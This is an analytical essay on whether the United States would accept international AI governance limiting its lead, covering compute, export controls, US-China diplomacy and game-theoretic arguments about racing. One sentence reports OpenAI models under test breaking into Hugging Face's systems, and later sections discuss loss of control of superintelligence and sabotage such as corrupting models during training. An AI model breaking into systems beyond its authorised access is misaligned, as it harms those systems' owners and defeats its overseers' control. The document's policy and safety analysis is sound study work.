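# Would the United States Accept International AI Governance That Limits Its Dominance?

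## What does American dominance in AI consist of, and what could an agreement limit?

The United States leads the world in artificial intelligence (AI). American companies build most of the strongest AI models, and most of the chips that train and run such models are in American data centres. International AI governance means rules and institutions through which states would manage AI together. A *governance plan* is any proposed set of these rules and institutions for developing advanced AI, from a hotline for reporting incidents to a joint project or an outright ban. No plan could do much without the agreement of the United States, because it holds most of the hardware, and some plans would reduce or end its lead.

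*Dominance* in AI means a lead large enough to let one state set terms for others, economically, militarily or in rule-making. A country can be some months ahead without being able to do that. It can also be ahead in one respect and behind in another. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, describes a competition breaking up into separate contests over models, computing infrastructure, standards, and physical systems such as robots and weapons, where an edge in one does not automatically carry over to the rest.

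### The parts of the lead

The American lead is widest in *compute*, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share is smaller when measured by ownership instead of location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% at that date, though some of it is outside the United States.

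Smuggling makes these figures less certain. Analysts measure compute in units of the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

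Nvidia, an American company that designs chips but doesn't manufacture them, accounts for over 60% of world AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, its main Chinese rival, will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, and that share could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which together give it a lead of about 100 to 1. The United States depends on one Taiwanese foundry for most of the chips in its AI data centres, but Epoch AI rates China 2.7 times as vulnerable to semiconductor supply shocks.

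American companies and investors help sustain the country's hardware lead and benefit from it. *Frontier AI*, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the work that produces them, is expensive. The American companies usually at the frontier are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of the first two. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Private investment in American AI came to $285.9 billion, according to the Stanford index as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

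Military use is the hardest part of American dominance in AI to measure from outside, and the closest public measure is skill at cyber attack. In July 2026 the British and American government testing bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a separate test of 41 flaws in browser software, the best American models ran code of their choosing on the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. Such an advantage matters to armed forces and intelligence agencies, but JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) assumes that China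 will develop comparable technology.

American dominance looks least secure in its influence over standards. JPMorganChase says the United States is betting on having the best models, while China is betting on spreading cheap, good-enough ones at home and across the developing world. It adds that whoever supplies the infrastructure there also gains a say over technical standards. Many Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. A ministry that has built its services on such a model has little reason to follow American rules for AI.

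### How many months ahead?

People usually measure the American lead over Chinese models in months, and estimates from 2026 range from a few weeks to about eight months. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two kinds of gap. Published figures nearly always give the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader first reached the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, and it is much less certain because it is a forecast.

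On Epoch AI's general index of capability, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) then reported that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one ranking of front-end coding. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cited analysts who put the gap at "weeks". By December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best American model on public sale.

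Estimates of the gap differ partly because they were made on different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because a backward-looking gap grows by a day every day until the follower's next release. An estimate from launch week therefore always makes the follower look closer than one made later in the release cycle.

The skill being tested matters at least as much. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind closed ones in general ability. The lag is longer for cyber attack, at 6 to 7 months in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and 4 to 7 months in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to judge all past models by a single set of benchmarks,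 because each benchmark belongs to the period in which it was written.

Percentages also mislead, because a small difference in score can correspond to a lag of months. The Stanford index found a difference of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, which Caixin Global reported as near parity. On the scale Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the American leader 368, a difference of about 8% that corresponds to the 93 days.

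Judging by the public figures for late 2026, the United States leads by about three months in general ability and perhaps twice that in cyber attack. The largest unknown is what the laboratories have not released. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which a government weighing an agreement would also care about. The United States has seven times as much compute, yet its models are only months ahead.

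### How export controls turn chips into leverage

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American controls on AI chips. These also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a company can need a US licence to ship chips from a plant in Taiwan.

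BIS has generally tightened these controls since October 2022, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened them in January 2026. Applications to sell China the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip at the time, had faced a presumption of denial and would now be reviewed case by case. In May, BIS tightened the controls again with guidance confirming that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad also need licences, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A Chinese laboratory could still rent time on chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre without importing or owning any.

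Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule of 19 November 2026 applies to renting. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 of them, a small installation by frontier standards. The rule counts networked sites together, so operators cannot stay below the threshold by spreading the work across them. It also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the sale. Data centres that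 already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. BIS (2026) calls the technology it is protecting "super intelligence" chips and servers. The Trump administration uses that phrase for AI in general, whereas researchers use *superintelligence* to mean AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

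All this gives Washington both a threat and an offer to make to China, and it needs no one else's consent to make either. Three million H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that Chinese models could slip up to nine months behind because of export controls combined with a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs. Smuggling weakens Washington's leverage, and so would a Chinese chip industry that caught up. Washington can also use part of this leverage only once, because it cannot take back chips it has sold.

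### Six kinds of plan and five freedoms

An agreement could limit five freedoms that the United States now has:

- speed: its companies may develop AI as fast as they can;
- size of lead: it may widen its distance from rivals, including by denying them chips;
- secrecy: it may keep models, methods and data centres out of foreign sight;
- military use: it may put AI to any military purpose that its own law allows;
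- freedom from a foreign vote: no other government can block or overrule its decisions on AI.

Governance plans fall into six broad kinds. The lightest is information exchange, where governments warn each other of accidents and keep a hotline open for a crisis. Shared testing standards go a little further, with the parties agreeing on how to test models for dangerous abilities and perhaps on a ban on releasing untested ones. Limits on particular uses ban certain applications, such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, but don't restrict development. In a verified slowdown, the parties limit the pace or scale of training and accept *verification*, the means by which each checks that the others comply. A joint development project pools compute and researchers from several states to build frontier AI. A halt stops all frontier development until the parties agree to resume.

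| Plan | Speed | Size of lead | Secrecy | Military use | Foreign vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information exchange, hotline | no | no | slightly | no | no |
| Shared testing standards | slightly | no | partly | no | if a joint body sets the tests |
| Limits on particular uses | no | hardly | if inspectors check | yes | no |
| Verified slowdown | yes | depends on the design | yes | indirectly | on changes to the limit |
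| Joint development project | depends on the design | yes | yes | probably | yes |
| Halt | yes | yes | yes | for future systems | on restarting |

Only the second column concerns the American lead itself. A rule can greatly restrict what the United States does without reducing its lead, provided it restricts every country equally. A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions would leave the lead intact, as would a hotline. A requirement to sell chips to any buyer, or to give model weights to a joint project, would reduce it directly.

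A slowdown that imposes the same terms on both countries can either lengthen or eliminate the American lead. Suppose China is three months behind. If both countries halve their pace, the distance between their models stays the same, but China needs six months to cover that distance, so the American lead doubles in calendar time. If both instead accept a fixed ceiling at today's American level, China continues at its old pace and catches up in three months. A halt that freezes each country at its current level would nominally preserve the gap, but most halts would set one ceiling for all, and the United States would also give up the chance to pull further ahead.

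International relations scholars distinguish between *absolute gains*, which are what a state gets from a deal compared with having no deal, and *relative gains*, which are what it gets compared with its rivals. Suppose that AI is worth 100 to the United States and 80 to China without an agreement, and 110 and 105 with one. Both countries gain in absolute terms, by 10 and 25, but the United States loses 15 in relative terms because its lead falls from 20 to 5. A government that cares only about its own total would sign, while one that cares only about its lead would refuse. If Washington cares about both, and values each point of lead at *k* points of its own benefit, it signs when 10 is more than 15*k*, or when *k* is below two thirds. If the deal instead brought each side 10, the lead would stay at 20 and *k* would not matter.

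## Which international AI commitments has the US government accepted or refused?

The US government has responded to enough international AI proposals since 2023 to test whether, as many people expect, it signs agreements that leave its lead alone and refuses those that would shrink it. The responses come from two administrations with opposite attitudes to regulation and to the United Nations. If the wish to stay ahead drives American policy, this pattern should appear under both.

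### The Biden years

The Biden administration joined most of the international statements on AI open to it and wrote several of them. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, along with China, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the danger together, but they accepted no limits on what anyone could build. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. It covers development and human rights, leaves out military AI and has no legal force.

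The United States also drafted a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but not China or Russia. States that endorse it agree to test their military AI, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch off a system that acts in unintended ways. The Pentagon already had rules like these, so for other states, endorsing the declaration mostly meant adopting American practice. Dozens of states wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which would have gone much further, but the Biden administration opposed it.

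The United States and China held one round of official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already written the same rule into its nuclear policy in 2022, so the statement required no change in US policy. It also gave Washington a Chinese commitment, though with no way to verify it.

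The Biden administration came closest to accepting a binding obligation in September 2024, when it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy. The convention exempts national security and lets each government decide how to apply the principles to private companies. Biden left office without ratifying it.

### Paris, New Delhi and the United Nations

In February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, the United States refused to sign the closing statement of the AI summit in Paris. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed it. The statement called for AI that was inclusive, ethical and sustainable, and would not have limited any freedom that matters to the American lead. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that heavy regulation could kill the industry. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, later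 described that speech as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Britain also refused to sign, complaining that the text was vague on global governance and weak on national security.

The administration explained its reasons more fully in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan treats technological dominance as a national security goal and accuses international bodies of promoting burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, some of them under Chinese influence. It recommends exporting American AI to allies and arguing for lighter rules in those bodies. China published its own Global AI Governance Action Plan three days later. Just Security interprets the Chinese plan as an indication of direction and the American plan as more prescriptive, because it is more closely tied to government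 policy.

At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the administration extended this opposition to an international scientific panel with no governing power, which the General Assembly had created to summarise research on AI. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. American diplomats argued that AI governance was outside the UN's competence.

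That same month, the United States declined to endorse a set of non-binding principles on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, although it had supported similar texts in 2023 and 2024. China also declined, and 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the principles. Two weeks later in New Delhi, the United States joined more than 80 countries, including China, in a general declaration on spreading the benefits of AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) nonetheless lists "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty" among the delegation's themes. In practice, the sovereignty the United States offered meant that other countries would run AI systems it supplied.

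### Pax Silica and China's rival organisation

The Trump administration builds international arrangements on AI when it can write the terms. Pax Silica is a State Department initiative, launched in December 2025, to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other goods that AI depends on. Its founding declaration is non-binding. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), ten new partners joined at a second summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The European Union was one of the new partners, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents joining as a way to make supply chains more resilient.

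At the June summit the United States and 34 other countries also signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which press reports usually call the declaration on AI opportunity. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The signatories promise each other restraint in regulating AI, which is the opposite of what most governance plans propose, and the statement did not restrict anything the US government wanted to do.

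The benefits for partners are less clear. The first funding notice offered three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million, starting with a pilot system to speed up shipments through Panama's ports. Participants in the Brookings discussion asked what the initiative had to offer without a public roadmap. They added that many signatories wanted assurances of continued access to American frontier models, because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports complaints that the grouping is unfocused, centres on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico, but he still thinks well of its potential.

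In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed an alternative body for AI cooperation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi promoted it that autumn at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, which Trump had left before the leaders' session. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. The signatories included few African countries and no Western ones. Chinese officials present WAICO as a way for developing countries to build their own AI instead of depending on a few American companies.

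This pitch includes a complaint about American export controls. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". If WAICO obliged its members to share chips or models, joining would directly reduce the American lead. So far it requires very little of them. Speakers at the Brookings meeting called it an exercise in optics without clear commitments, and said that China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. American absence from WAICO is therefore weak evidence of how Washington would respond to a real bargain.

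### The September summit with Xi

Diplomacy with China in the second half of 2026 is the most informative part of the record, because China is the one country whose restraint the United States would need in return for its own. Trump's visit to Beijing in May had already produced new channels for consultation, but the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* found their promise uncertain. In July, Asia Times (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two governments were planning their first official AI dialogue under Trump. Chinese commentators attributed the American interest to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

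Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York just before the September summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Security Council for shared international rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding ways for governments to check on one another and finally a worldwide alert system. On 24 September, before meeting Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and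 that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" A few hours later Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control.

At the summit, the US and China established an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' nearly matching descriptions together. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported the American claim that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) places it in November.

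Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which events would be serious enough for the channel or how much each side would disclose. That summer, for example, OpenAI models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the published wording does not make clear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing. A narrow definition would make reporting largely voluntary, while a broad one would oblige the United States to tell its main rival about failures inside its leading laboratories. Those reports might reveal what unreleased models can do.

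Trump's acceptance of the channel is compatible with his refusal of new guardrails. The channel is for use after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't limit what anyone may develop beforehand, as the guardrails he refused would have. He soon repeated the refusal. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that he had turned down joint safety work and announced a voluntary accord with American companies instead. Beijing had just called the new dialogue an "important pathway" for AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

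### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious dialogue than the September texts had. Besides the alert channel, he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. Sharing testing methods would leave each country free to release any model it liked, but the exchange would involve work that laboratories and intelligence agencies guard closely.

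Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described a disagreement much like September's, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition.

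The one specific result came out the next day, in Bessent's interview with CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require human involvement even when a ship's defences choose which incoming missile to shoot at, while the second would require it only for the launch of a major operation, so a commander who approved the launch could leave every later choice of target to software.

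More than a week later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The pledge does go beyond the 2024 statement by covering conventional as well as nuclear force. The US administration that made it also guards its military freedom closely. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president had ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products.

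Whether the promised November dialogue took place depends on whether the leaders' own conversation in Shenzhen counts. The Korea Times had guessed in September that "the next exchange" meant that conversation, and Bessent said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. AsiaOne's account of his interview after the conversation mentions no separate session of officials. Neither government appears to have published an agenda, a list of participants or an agreed text from such a session. The military pledge exists as a political statement, but there is no public sign that the two sides exchanged testing methods or that the incident channel is working.

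### The record, sorted by freedom

The table lists the main proposals, the US response to each, and the freedom each would have limited. It includes China's wish for looser chip controls, which Roytburg counted among Xi's main requests in September.

| Date | Proposal | American answer | Freedom limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–24 | Binding treaty on autonomous weapons | opposed | military use |
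| 2023 | Declaration on military AI | drafted | military use, slightly |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | signed | none |
| Mar 2024 | UN resolution on trustworthy AI | drafted | none |
| Sep 2024 | Council of Europe convention | signed, did not ratify | speed, slightly |
| Nov 2024 | Human control of nuclear use | agreed with China | military use |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | refused | none |
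| 2025–26 | Central global governance of AI | refused | freedom from a foreign vote |
| Feb 2026 | Military principles, A Coruña | refused | military use, slightly |
| Feb 2026 | UN scientific panel | voted against | none |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration | signed | none |
| Jun 2026 | AI Opportunity statement | drafted | none |
| Jul 2026 | WAICO | stayed out | none so far |
| Sep 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | agreed with China | secrecy, slightly |
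| Sep–Oct 2026 | New guardrails or joint safety work | refused | speed, depending on terms |
| Sep–Nov 2026 | Looser chip controls | refused, then tightened | size of lead |
| Nov 2026 | Humans in major military decisions | agreed with China | military use |

The US government accepted nine of these 17 proposals, and none of the nine would shrink its lead. This is weak evidence that it protects its lead above all, because only one of the 17, the request for chips, would clearly have shrunk it. A government that picked nine proposals at random would leave that one out 47% of the time. The evidence is stronger if central global governance and joint guardrails also count as threats to the lead, since random choice would leave out all three only 8% of the time. Equal limits need not shrink the lead, so whether those two should count depends on their terms, which nobody wrote down.

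The evidence fits the other half of the hypothesis less well. Washington also refused the Paris statement, the A Coruña principles and the UN panel, all of which would have left its lead intact. It doesn't always protect that lead when acting on its own, either. In January 2026 it loosened export controls on H200 chips although no agreement required it to, but Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

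### Is it the lead, or something else?

Two pairs of decisions help separate the possible motives, because the proposals within each pair would have affected the US lead in AI about equally. In the first pair, the United States refused the Paris text but joined the New Delhi one, although both were broad and non-binding and China signed both. Ideology explains this difference fairly well. The Paris text used the language of inclusion and sustainability that the new administration was attacking at home, whereas New Delhi's theme of spreading AI suited a government that wanted to sell it. Britain also refused the Paris text, though it had no comparable lead to defend, which is another reason not to attribute the US refusal to a desire for dominance.

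The second pair is A Coruña and Shenzhen. Within nine months, Washington refused a political statement on restraint in military AI in A Coruña and agreed to another in Shenzhen. China had declined the principles in A Coruña but made the same promise as the United States in Shenzhen, so a government concerned with relative gains would prefer the Shenzhen statement. But the Biden administration had drafted and endorsed its own military declaration without China, so refusing to commit before China does is the present administration's position and not a fixed American one.

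Hostility to the UN best explains the vote against the scientific panel. The panel summarises research and can't slow an American company or inspect a data centre. American officials may have feared that its reports would later justify binding rules, in which case they were acting early to avoid being bound by other countries' votes. But hostility to the UN doesn't explain every refusal, because neither the Paris summit nor the meeting in A Coruña was a UN event, and Trump's refusal of joint safety work in October concerned a bilateral arrangement with China.

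A general dislike of regulation would explain the AI Opportunity statement and the executive order of 2 June 2026, which sets up voluntary government access to new models for up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing. It explains the government's hold on Fable 5 less well. Because the administration is willing to delay an American company's model on its own authority, it objects less to restraint itself than to restraint that other governments have a say in. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, called the White House and its allies "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules. But 34 countries joined the AI Opportunity statement, which suggests that the White House has more support than Gold describes, at least for a text that imposes no obligations.

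Doubt about the danger is the hardest motive to tell apart from attachment to the lead, because either is enough to make Trump refuse a deal. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) noted that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. The Straits Times reported that in September he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In the earlier example's terms, someone who thinks the danger is small sees little gain in a deal, and someone who prizes the lead puts a high value *k* on each point of it.

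The agreements imply that the administration sees some danger it shares with China, since an incident channel that doesn't reduce the US lead is worth having only if incidents could be serious. Bessent, at least, speaks as if it does. He also maintains that American laboratories must stay ahead because this is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the military pledge has "nothing to do with competition". On his account, Washington can cooperate where doing so doesn't affect the AI race.

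After the change of administration in January 2025, the United States no longer routinely supported AI safety declarations and began voting against the UN's work on AI. Ideology and distrust of the UN explain that change better than the US lead in AI does, since the lead existed before it. But Biden's government also accepted no binding limit on frontier development and used export controls to hold China back. The desire to stay ahead is the more plausible explanation for these shared policies, though neither administration had to answer a detailed offer in which China accepted equal limits and inspections.

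## Why would the country in front want an agreement at all?

People who want the United States to join an agreement usually appeal to its self-interest. They argue that the leader would be safer with rules than without them, because a lead doesn't protect a country from its own AI systems or from what a frightened rival might do. A lead can also fade, and a country that expects this may prefer to settle the rules while it is still ahead.

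### Losing control of the winning system

*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this danger is greatest in exactly the circumstances that would make a race worth winning. Advocates of racing believe that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman grant both beliefs and reason from them as follows:

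1. A decisive advantage has to overcome nuclear weapons, because a country that can still retaliate is not at the winner's mercy.
2. Gradual progress would not provide such an advantage, since rivals would see it coming and either keep pace or interfere. It has to come from a sudden leap, probably by AI systems that build better AI systems.
3. Methods of control that work before the leap may fail after it, and developers would have very little time to invent new ones.
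4. Competition adds to the danger by drawing people and money away from research on control.
5. A system that can defeat any army can also defeat the army of the country that built it.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so a government could accept every step of their argument and still decide to build. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If Washington considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it builds, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

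The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the two countries are instead in a *trust dilemma*, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. As an illustration, they use payoffs of 10 for each country if both hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for a country that races alone and 0 for the one it leaves behind. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so even very imperfect inspections could give it enough assurance. But this result depends on the low value they give to racing alone. If that were worth 12, a country would do better to race however much it trusted its rival.

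### Would the winner stay on top?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a related argument about AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and revise its payoffs in three steps. Only the ranking of the payoffs is meant to matter.

| Payoff to one country | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Its rival races alone |
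|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting lasting supremacy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers in the first revision go beyond AI that resists control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also count misuse by whoever commands an obedient AI, a preventive war, smaller disruptions that build up until society breaks down, and a gradual transfer of decisions from people to machines. All four would remain even if developers solved the technical problem of making AI do what they intend. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because finding out that a model is dangerous helps only if the developer can then stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

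Advocates of racing reply that a slowdown would also delay safety research, since researchers need advanced models to study. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks this was true in 2023 but no longer is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He now thinks existing models are informative enough that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

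The second revision is that the leader may be unable to gain a decisive advantage. That may require a very large gap, such as having AI at level 30 when the rival is at level 15, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone could open one. A follower can train on the leader's outputs or steal the model itself. They put AI companies' security at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means withstanding the most capable states. Military power also depends on making large numbers of weapons, and factories don't speed up as quickly as software.

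An *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems design better ones at an ever faster rate, could still turn a three-month lead into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such speed would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI. An intelligence explosion deserves more weight now than when they wrote, because Amodei reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is getting better at building the next generation of AI.

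Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being the dominant strategy after the second revision. By their own numbers, though, racing is still as good as restraint against a cautious rival and better against one that races, so a careful government would still race. Only the last revision makes restraint the better choice against a cautious rival, and it assumes that cooperation brings large benefits, which a sceptic in Washington would dispute. Their doubts about supremacy also weaken some other reasons for an agreement, because if the winner cannot dominate anyone, coming second is less terrible and a rival has less cause to attack.

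### A rival might strike first

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any country that bids for sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished, because they would be in danger whether the bid succeeded or the bidder lost control of its system. Sabotage is feasible because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage.

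Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder that starts with espionage. The second rung is covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training or making its chips fail more often, and the third is open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. The fourth is missile strikes on the same targets, and the highest is wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Putting data centres underground would not prevent all of these attacks, because hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. Construction could also take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

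Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for the United States. If China can spy on an American project, it can steal the results and keep pace, and if it cannot, it has more reason to attack. They find three ways out, none of them attractive. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no need to race. The United States might keep the project secret, but that is unlikely given the buildings and electricity it would need. Or China might expect to win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that neither country could spare time for safety.

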